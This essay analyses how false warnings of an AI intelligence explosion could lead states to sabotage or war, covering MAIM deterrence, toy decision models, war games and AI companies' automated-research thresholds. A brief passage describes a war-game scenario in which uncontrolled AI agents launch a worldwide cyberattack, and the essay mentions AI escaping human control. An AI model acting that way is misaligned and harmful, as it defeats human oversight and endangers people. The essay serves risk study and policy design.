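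Finally, Arnold argues that spying can itself cause escalation, because a government can't easily tell whether a foreign spy came to measure its progress or steal its research. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway, and that verification could eventually supplement espionage. This is true, but a spy caught copying a model would still cause more trouble when tensions were already high.

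Their broader reply is that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They accept that it could plausibly push states towards "early or miscalculated escalation", and think that agreed transparency measures would reduce the risk. MAIM didn't create the problem, but Arnold's objection holds until such measures exist, because a threat to sabotage a certain kind of research is only as reliable as the threatening state's ability to recognise that research.

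### Bluff and forgery

Arnold expects states to understate their progress, since a rival that thinks it is ahead has less reason to attack. A government might also exaggerate its progress to look too strong to challenge, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. Either kind of deception is easier when outsiders can't inspect the research.

An analyst can learn little from an official denial. When American agencies accused the six Chinese firms of distillation, China's foreign ministry called the claims smears. A government might well say this whether or not an accusation was true, and a statement that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the probability that the accusation is true. The same would apply to an assurance that no intelligence explosion was under way.

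Forged evidence could come from a third country, a criminal or an activist as well as from the rival. Modern AI can write a convincing internal memo with plausible charts, so polish is no longer much evidence of where a document came from. Technical claims are harder to fake well, because analysts can compare them with what they know about the hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* tested the claims in a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder against public disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. Such checks can expose an impossible claim about chips, but they are much weaker against a forged memo that says only that a company's AI has begun to speed up its own research.

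## Would a false warning lead to sabotage or war?

A false report of an intelligence explosion probably wouldn't lead a government to go to war. It might well lead to sabotage, which costs less and is easier to deny, but sabotage could start a fight that neither side had planned. How far the government went would depend partly on the quality of the report, but at least as much on what its leaders already believed a rival could do with far better AI.

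### Why a state might strike first

States usually tolerate a rival's technical progress because they expect to catch up, but an intelligence explosion might end that expectation. Hendrycks and Khoja think the leader's ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else is a greater danger to a lagging state than any single superweapon.

The leader could promise not to exploit its lead, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon gave the standard account in 1995. In an invented example, two states share something worth 100. A war today would destroy 20 and leave each with 40. If one state is about to make a breakthrough, both would do better than fighting if this leader kept 55 and gave the other state 45. But after the breakthrough, the leader could cut the 45 to 5. The other state knows this, so it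 may prefer to fight now and get 40.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies this problem to a United States that is about to reach superintelligence and a China that is not. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had superintelligence, because international pressure would no longer work on it. The United States could build American AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a new model without this rule. Delaney expects it would be reluctant to restrict itself this much.

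The lagging state may also think that it has to act soon, because a rival with superintelligence could probably protect its data centres from attack. This makes a false warning more dangerous, because the state could lose its chance to attack while it checks the warning.

States with similar motives have often held back. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. Four decades later the Soviet Union lost its empire and then broke up, and it did not start a major war to prevent either.

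### MAIM and its ladder

Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. They predicted that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" rather than wait for a rival to turn superintelligence against them (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). They also recommended that states turn this impulse into a system of deterrence.

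*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how the attacks would form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a mild attack gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether it is enough.

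Delaney gives a more detailed list of what China might do, from least to most severe:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables
- repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the country

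He thinks the likelihood falls greatly from the top of this list to the bottom.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival finishes its project. They regard this as self-defence because they see the attempt to gain total dominance as the aggressive act. They want states to discuss their red lines, agree on inspections and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as an escalation.

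False warnings weaken this kind of deterrence. A threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to hold back only if holding back makes sabotage less likely. Let D be the damage from sabotage, d the chance of suffering it if the state races ahead, f the chance of suffering it anyway because of a false warning, and G what the state would gain by racing. The threat works if

D × (d − f) > G

Suppose D is 100, G is 60 and d is 90%. If f is 10%, the left side is 80, which is more than G, so the state holds back. If f is 40%, the left side falls to 50, which is less than G, so the state races because its rivals may well sabotage it even if it holds back.

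The ladder also has a problem when the target has not begun an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if other ways of communicating fail, a rival will learn from the first attacks that it has crossed a line. But an innocent state would not know what to stop, and might conclude that the attacker wanted to hold back its ordinary AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a rival responds to pressure by hardening its projects and refusing to negotiate, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But an innocent state would probably also protect its data centres after an attack, and its response would then seem to confirm the false warning.

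### What a preventive attack would need

Burdette and Demelash, two RAND researchers, have looked most closely at when these pressures would lead to war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they consider three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

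*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the factors that RAND's study considers most important: the size and character of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last factor includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

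A warning of an intelligence explosion would affect several of these beliefs at once, because it would suggest that the shift was large and fast and that the leader might stay ahead. It would not be evidence of whether an attack would work or what the attacker would lose, which are the factors that make war unlikely.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI first. A false warning about a state's own AI could therefore be dangerous too. If leaders wrongly believed that their companies had started an intelligence explosion, they might attack a rival that was close behind in order to protect a decisive lead they didn't have. Better spying on the rival would not correct that mistake, because it would be about their own laboratories.

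### A toy model of the decision

A simple model shows how much the stakes matter. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, q the chance that an attack works, L the loss it would prevent and C its cost. An attack pays if

p × q × L > C

which means that p has to exceed C / (q × L). This is the weather forecasters' rule with one addition, the chance that the protection fails. All the figures here are invented.

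| Loss prevented (L) | Chance the attack works (q) | Cost (C) | Attack pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 100%, so never |
| 1,000 | 50% | 110 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 310 | 62% |

In the example from the section on base rates, a single alarm had a 15.5% chance of being true. A leader who valued the loss at 100 would not attack on that evidence, but one who valued it at 1,000 would, even if the two agreed on every fact about the warning. At 1,000, the threshold for attacking is 2%, the same as the base rate, so almost any alarm would be enough.

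The last two rows add the risk of nuclear war. Suppose such a war would be as bad as domination by the rival, a loss of 1,000. A 10% chance that the attack leads to nuclear war adds 100 to C and raises the threshold from 2% to 22%. A 30% chance adds 300 and raises it to 62%. If the chance of nuclear war is above 49%, attacking is worse than not attacking even when the warning is certainly true. Arguments for attacking are therefore badly one-sided if they include the survival of the state in L but leave nuclear war out of C.

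The model can also put a value on waiting for more evidence. Suppose p is 25%, L is 100, q is 50% and C is 10. Attacking now is worth 2.5 on average. The state could instead wait for a second, independent indicator that triggers in 90% of real explosions and 10% of other cases. This indicator has a 30% chance of triggering. If it does, the probability of an explosion rises to 75% and an attack is worth 27.5. If it does not, the probability falls to 3.6% and the state does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 30% of 27.5, or 8.25, more than three times as much as attacking now. Waiting remains better unless the delay cuts the attack's chance of success from 50% to below about 24%.

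The result changes if L is 1,000. Even when the second indicator gives no warning, the 3.6% probability is above the 2% threshold, so the state would attack either way and the new evidence has no value to it. Better monitoring would help a government that valued the loss at 100 avoid a mistaken attack, but it would not restrain one that valued the loss at 1,000 and ignored the danger of escalation.

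### Where is the red line?

In MIRI's essay, Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat must also be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened penalty must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and that side must respond to incentives.

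He thinks MAIM's biggest problem is the red line. Hendrycks's example, fully automated AI research, comes very late and leaves little room for error between acceptable work and a decisive advantage. A country could also approach the line in many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Moving the line earlier creates a different problem, because training a model to be better at ordinary programming will probably make it better at AI research too. Developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do, and they often improve it considerably after training.

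A state needs good information before it can sensibly threaten sabotage, but under MAIM the threat of sabotage is expected to produce that information by pressing rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular. A state could avoid the problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail, and he expects states to resist it.

Wildeford and Delaney make the same complaint in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, comparing AI with nuclear attack. A missile launch is a distinct event that a state can usually see and trace to a country. False alarms still happened during the Cold War, even though everyone agreed on what a missile was. Progress in AI research is gradual, possibly hidden and open to interpretation.

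Delaney gives the best reply to this objection in a later piece he wrote alone. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member country shoots it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever responded, so a vague red line may deter. However, the country making the threat must then decide after the fact whether someone has crossed the line, and a frightened government could easily decide wrongly. Even if vagueness makes a state that is deliberately racing more cautious, it would not protect a state that its rival had misjudged.

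### Would sabotage work?

If the warning were false, there would be no intelligence explosion for an attack to stop. But leaders would think the warning might be true, so whether they tried sabotage would depend partly on whether they expected it to work.

MIRI's essay argues that most sabotage would only cause a delay. Companies watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference, and they could restart from the last undamaged copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is spread across many sites and operators, and staff could switch off the power if they detected an attack.

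Delay matters little to a state that thinks world dominance or its own survival is at stake. Abecassis therefore expects that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, meaning attacks on targets other than AI, which are more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A line there is easier to monitor, but it means giving up some benefits of AI for a time.

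Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made a similar point in a critique. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also defend itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. Besides the size of the data centres, they point to supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They think sabotage can work without stopping a rival completely, because a rival that has to spend heavily on protection has less left for research. Delaney adds that China might only need to claim it had planted malicious code in an American model. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work, even if the claim was false.

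The other obstacle is retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and might also believe that they could keep up by copying or stealing American models. Firing missiles at a data centre would also be far outside accepted behaviour, because training AI is a normal commercial activity.

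Delaney later gave rough probabilities for the steps in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reached superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. The first two alone give a 42% chance of serious sabotage, which includes about a 17% chance that sabotage occurs and the United States does not back down.

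These are one analyst's guesses. He treats the steps as largely independent, though he acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response. His estimates also seem hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely. Much of the difference is probably in what they are estimating, since Delaney's 42% includes cyberattacks and untraceable sabotage, which two states could exchange for months without being at war.

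### Vulnerability or resilience

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM's worst feature is its effect on stability. Each side would study the other's AI with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM would make peace depend on each side's readiness to strike first, which reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on the knowledge that a first strike would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself and think that rules for sabotage are better than panic.

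The two camps give opposite advice about data centres. MAIM calls for AI projects to stay vulnerable, so that no state can escape deterrence. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, defend and duplicate its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, combined with ways to counter fast-changing military uses of AI. It presents this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not as a way to win the race. RAND's study of preventive attack, as Clark quotes it, also favours dispersed and hardened data centres.

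Making data centres more resilient to attack is the better protection against false warnings. In the toy model, an attack with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile if the warning is more than 20% likely to be true. Cutting the chance of success to 10% raises that threshold to 100%, so attacking brings no net gain even if the warning is certainly true. While data centres remain vulnerable, the threshold stays low whether the warning is true or false.

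Hardening data centres creates a risk while the work is under way. Suppose a rival learns that an attack has a 50% chance of success now but will have only a 10% chance in a year, when the new defences are ready. A false warning during that year would be especially dangerous, because the rival would think it had to attack soon or not at all. Hardening data centres gradually, and well before anyone fears an explosion, would reduce this risk.

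Mazarr is less worried about a sudden shift in power than MAIM's proponents are. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment that lets one country dominate. He thinks leaders will notice this and be reassured. He may be right about how AI will develop, but a false warning could make gradual progress look sudden. Mazarr accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that one clear threshold could change how both governments think.

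### Disbelief as a restraint

At present, a false warning is less likely to prompt an attack partly because many leaders would not believe even a true one. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and think this disbelief also makes leaders underestimate the danger that AI could escape human control. An evident intelligence explosion could end the disbelief. As a precedent for what might follow, they cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States risked nuclear war over missiles it feared would change the balance of power.

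People who want governments to take AI seriously face an awkward choice, because telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could make preventive attacks more likely. Clark asks whether it is better to inform them fully, or mostly to avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. He notes that most people would immediately call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he doesn't think that settles the matter.

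Silence seems the worse option, because a single dramatic event could remove the safeguard of disbelief overnight. Leaders who had never thought about an intelligence explosion would then have to judge a warning in a hurry. They would probably hear about the stakes before the error rates, because the stakes are easier to explain. In the toy model, such a leader would quickly raise L from 100 to 1,000 and leave the other figures unchanged. Leaders who had heard both sides beforehand would at least know that the warning might be false and that an attack might fail.

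Officials could also be too sceptical. After dismissing several false warnings, they might ignore a real intelligence explosion until the rival's lead was obvious. If Rendall and colleagues are right, that is when officials would be most tempted to risk war.

### Reciprocal fear

A state can end up in a preventive war it didn't want. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The danger comes from the advantage of acting first, even if neither person is aggressive.

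A false warning about AI could start the same process. Suppose country A is wrongly warned that country B has an intelligence explosion under way. A doesn't attack, but as a precaution it puts its cyber forces on alert, moves copies of its best models to secret sites and cuts its data centres off from foreign networks. B sees this, wonders whether A is about to sabotage it, and takes the same precautions. A now sees B hiding its models and protecting its data centres, as a country with an intelligence explosion might do.

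A's analysts could easily misread B's secrecy as confirmation of an explosion. Suppose they had put the probability of an explosion at 15.5% after the original alarm, and think such secrecy is three times as likely during an explosion as at other times. Their estimate rises to about 35%, above the toy model's 20% threshold for an attack. But B would have reacted to A's alert the same way with or without an explosion, so its precautions are almost no evidence of one, and the estimate should have stayed near 15.5%.

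Whether a cycle of precautions dies down depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If each reaction is half as large as the last, all the steps add up to twice the first. If each is 90% as large as the last, they add up to ten times the first. If each side matches the other in full, the cycle never stops by itself. Perroots helped to stop such a cycle in November 1983 by not raising American readiness.

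The fear would be worst if AI seemed to threaten nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues discuss the worry that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that states could defeat such attempts with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

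A crisis over Taiwan is the most likely setting for escalation, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less extreme if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. A false warning could then reach commanders who were already choosing targets, whereas in a quiet year officials would probably investigate it for weeks.

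### Responses short of war

Governments have several milder options, and each of them can also do harm if the warning is false.

| Response | If the warning is true | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Crash AI programme | May narrow the rival's lead, but leaves less time for safety work | Starts or speeds up a race, and is hard to cancel |
| Export controls on chips | Do little at first, because the rival can use chips it already has | Cost trade, and make the rival more suspicious |
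| Cyber sabotage | Delays the rival for an unknown time | Attacks a country that had done nothing unusual, and invites retaliation |
| State seizure of a domestic laboratory | Gives officials access to the evidence and the power to stop the work | Disrupts a company, and may look like a secret military project |

A crash programme is probably the most tempting response, because it looks decisive and doesn't attack anyone. RAND has modelled the choice to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. A false warning raises the perceived benefits without reducing the perceived risks. Such programmes can outlast the evidence for them, as Kennedy's missile build-up did. A programme started in response to a false warning could also produce real signs of acceleration, which the rival would then detect.

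Export controls work too slowly to stop an intelligence explosion that has already begun. They may help earlier, since a state with fewer chips would have less computing power for automated research. A government that imposed them suddenly after a warning would mainly reveal that it was alarmed.

A false warning seems most likely to provoke cyber sabotage. Cyberattacks between rivals are already common, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that military cyber commands prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. A leader could choose a cyberattack without ordering new forces or persuading the public. Secrecy makes the decision easier, but it also excludes people who might have questioned the evidence.

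Sabotage can also destroy the means of correcting the error. Hackers with access to a rival's network can use it to spy or to do damage, but doing damage often reveals the access. The victim then closes the hole and tightens its security, so the attacker loses a source that might have shown the warning to be false. The victim might also blame the wrong country. Training runs and power supplies sometimes fail by accident, and after one proven attack every such failure would look suspicious.

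A government that seized one of its own country's laboratories would learn more than from any other measure, and would harm no foreign country. It could compare the company's records with the warning and, if necessary, stop the work. But it would probably do this in secret, and foreign analysts might see only that soldiers or officials had moved in and that researchers had stopped talking. A rival that remembered how Iraq hid its nuclear work after Osirak could easily assume that this too was a secret weapons programme. Ordering the company to let inspectors in would be a less dramatic step and would give officials most of the same information.

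### What war games have found

Nobody has observed governments responding to an intelligence explosion, so the nearest evidence comes from exercises in which people play their leaders. Abecassis, in MIRI's essay, reports on two tabletop games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but in the games he had seen, spying, cyberattacks and even physical attacks never stopped AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is limited.

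The games support two of the doubts about MAIM. Players were quite willing to sabotage, and sabotage did not stop their rivals. The games also suggest that an exchange of covert attacks can settle into a stable pattern without becoming a war. But players don't risk a real war if they misjudge the other side, and whoever designs the game decides how well sabotage works. People who join a game about superintelligence also start out believing it is possible, so the games can't show how much disbelief would restrain real leaders.

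RAND runs a more formal series of exercises. Participants play the president's most senior security advisers, led by someone acting as the national security adviser. They receive a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, discuss what it means and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers one scenario, *Two Moonshots*. Another report in the series, also titled *Infinite Potential*, covers four runs of *Robot Insurgency*, in which AI agents that nobody controls launch a worldwide cyberattack. Players found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

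That finding matters for false warnings because a government could mistake an accident or a rogue AI for an act by a rival state. In *Robot Insurgency*, the attack was real, and the players had to find its source. A government warned of an intelligence explosion would also have to work out whether the warning was true.

A better test would give several groups the same ambiguous warning. An intelligence explosion would be under way in half of the games, and players would find out only at the end whether theirs was one of them. Researchers could count how often each group attacked and check whether groups that had to state a probability first were slower to attack. They could also vary how much damage players expected from a rival's superintelligence. If the toy model is roughly right, changing that expectation would affect the number of attacks more than adding a second indicator would.

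## How could warning thresholds be designed to avoid accidental escalation?

If officials agree in advance how much evidence justifies each response, they don't have to improvise when they are frightened. The leading AI companies already have warning thresholds for automated AI research, but they designed them to manage the dangers of their own models, not to keep rival governments from panicking. In 2026, it was also surprisingly hard to tell whether one company had crossed its own threshold.

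### What the companies have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two tests. The first is whether the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation. For the second test, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

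Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, which together give a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain. The baseline is the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, complete logs of its critical AI development work, and systematic checks on how its models behave. The company must also publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. None of these measures stops the research or directly warns a government.

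According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A false report that a competitor was close behind could therefore release Anthropic from one of the few commitments to slow down that remain in the policy.

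OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds differently in the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Company and date of framework | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's researchers, or progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | Stronger security, full logging, outside review |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | AI helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
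| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | AI is a superhuman researcher, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost | Stronger security |

A threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the fivefold threshold for OpenAI's top category. A government told only that "a company has crossed its threshold" would not know which threshold that was. OpenAI's fivefold test also requires the acceleration to last for months, whereas Anthropic can declare its threshold crossed based on a forecast.

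Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI also report measures of automation, such as how much their staff produce and how often people have to step in. Neither company has proposed a level of these measures at which it would limit anything. For example, when the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose from 1% to 26%, nobody had decided beforehand whether 26% was a reason for concern, or whether 50% would be.

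### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's judgments about this threshold have rested on weak evidence. By February 2026 its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk report that month still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

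The public version of that report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while the private version acknowledged that it might be higher. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely to be too high than too low. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

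Both positions are defensible, because the evidence cannot separate 1.9 from 2. METR's later estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In Anthropic's example, 1.9 corresponds to a 65-fold gain in a year, and the threshold of 2 corresponds to an 81-fold gain. The interval runs from 27-fold to about 470-fold. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, but someone who has to answer yes or no will say no.

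The cause of the acceleration was also uncertain. METR attributed most of it to AI, but Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that the staff had no consensus. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation is "plausibly" a substantial cause. This wording makes reviewers less likely to miss a real case, but they can honestly disagree about whether the condition holds.

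In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. On 9 November the company wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced in another filing that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. A foreign ministry that saw only one statement could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

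Nearly four months passed between 15 July and the announcement. If Anthropic had instead published a monthly estimate of the probability that it had crossed the threshold, readers might have seen the estimate rise from 40% to 60% over the summer. That would have been less of a shock than a sudden change from no to yes.

### Design rules and the failures they prevent

Little research on AI thresholds is about how to prevent escalation, so most rules for designing them to do so have to come from the failures of military warning. AI companies and researchers have proposed some of these rules for other reasons.

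An organisation should define the event and how it will calculate whether it has occurred before looking at the data. In April Anthropic got a speed-up of either 1.86 or 4.28 from the same graph, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. Suppose it had agreed beforehand to compare the latest twelve months with the period before them, and to raise an alarm at a factor of two. The result in April would have been about 1.3, based on rough readings from that graph. By October it would have been about 1.9, close enough to the threshold to justify an investigation.

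Exact rules can miss real danger. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues, and quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, said: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For instance, a rule based on benchmark scores might fail to trigger during a real intelligence explosion because the scores were already near their maximum. Reviewers should therefore also be able to raise an alarm when no indicator has crossed its threshold, provided they give their reasons in writing.

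The evidence should be of different kinds, as in the two-sensor rule for missile attack, and should reach the reviewers by different routes. For a quick check of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests of its own. That is a good mixture, but apart from METR's own tests and background knowledge, the information came from Anthropic, so a mistake or omission by the company could have affected most of it. It would be better to combine the company's capability index with an experiment by outsiders on how much AI contributes to the research.

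Requiring a signal to appear in two successive readings filters out flukes. But a false alarm caused by a flawed benchmark will probably recur in the second reading, so that reading should come from a different model, and preferably from a different set of tests.

Each level of evidence should lead to a response that officials can undo. Measures with few downsides make sense even when the alarm is probably false. Bodkin and colleagues propose a graduated scheme for a related problem, the loss of human understanding of AI-written research. Under their scheme, a team that can't explain its work to an auditor must stop developing it until it can, and after repeated failures the whole unit loses permission to release anything.

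A precaution should also expire after a fixed period unless someone renews it, so that it doesn't last longer than the evidence for it, as Kennedy's missile build-up did. But a precaution might lapse during a real intelligence explosion because busy officials forgot to renew it, so a specific person should be responsible for the renewal date.

The alarm should be separate from any decision to attack. In the American missile-warning system, officers assessed the data and only the president could order retaliation. The KGB's computer model separated the two less clearly, because a low enough score would automatically have triggered a warning to Soviet leaders. Crossing an AI warning threshold should trigger an investigation and precautions at home. No score should commit a government to sabotage, and the people who calculate the score should not also plan sabotage.

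Someone should also have the job of arguing that the signs have an innocent explanation. The KGB's officers in London kept their doubts to themselves because nobody had asked for them. An official advocate would have had to report those doubts. An acceleration in AI has fairly predictable innocent explanations: more chips, more staff, a larger model, a new method, or a change in the tests.

Israel's experience suggests that appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view helps less than one might hope. In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised its army against an Egyptian attack that never came. The head of military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and being right gave his opinion more weight that October, when he again thought war unlikely. This time Egypt and Syria attacked. Israeli military intelligence then set up an office to argue against the prevailing view, but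 the office still existed in October 2023, when Hamas surprised the country. Leaders can easily ignore a person whose job is to disagree, so a better rule might require them to answer the objections in writing before they act. The advocate should also have to argue the opposite case when officials want to dismiss an alarm.

Finally, organisations should rehearse their response and record every false alarm, which NORAD failed to do with its computer faults before June 1980. Companies could begin by applying their thresholds to past data. The 1.85-fold acceleration of 2024, for example, would have come close to a threshold of two, even though AI could hardly have caused it. Live drills are also useful, but they need separate computers and clear labels, because the false alarm of November 1979 was a test that appeared on a live screen.

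### A three-stage scheme

A scheme built on these rules could have three stages, each ruling out one kind of false warning. The time limits are illustrative.

| | Alert | AI-driven acceleration | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | One agreed indicator crosses its level | Outsiders confirm the faster pace, and an experiment points to AI as the main cause | The pace keeps rising over several new models, after allowing for extra chips and staff |
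| False warning it rules out | None yet | Faulty measurement, or progress from spending and hiring | A feedback loop too weak to keep going |
| Time limit | Report within three days | Six weeks after the alert | Three more months |
| Response | Keep all records, let reviewers in, tell one government office | Limit the newest model's use in AI research for 30 days, renewable | Government considers longer limits |
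| Who decides | The company or its outside reviewers | An independent panel | Elected leaders, after hearing the panel |

If a company's index jumps, the company tells the reviewers and a designated government office within three days, and nobody changes any military posture. The reviewers then check whether the tests or scoring have changed and whether the company recently bought more chips.

Meanwhile the company picks half of its research teams at random and has them use the previous model instead of the newest one for three weeks. Judges who don't know which teams kept the newest model then compare what each team achieved. If the teams without it fall far behind, the panel has evidence that the model is driving the acceleration, and this evidence doesn't depend on benchmarks or on what staff believe about their own productivity. A small difference would suggest that the model is not driving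 the acceleration, but only weakly, because three weeks is short for research and a team without the model could still benefit from work it did with the model earlier.

The last stage is the hardest to confirm. One possible test, based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, is whether each extra point on the capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The panel could measure this by repeating the experiment with each new model. It would also have to estimate how fast progress would have been without the company's new chips and staff, which is difficult.

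The earlier invented example, with a 2% chance of onset per quarter, gives a rough idea of how often each stage would occur. If each stage needs one more independent indicator with the same error rates as before, 1,000 quarters would bring:

| Stage reached | Real onsets (out of 20) | False alarms | Chance that the finding is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| AI-driven acceleration | 16 | 10 | 62% |
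| Self-sustaining acceleration | 15 | 1 | 94% |

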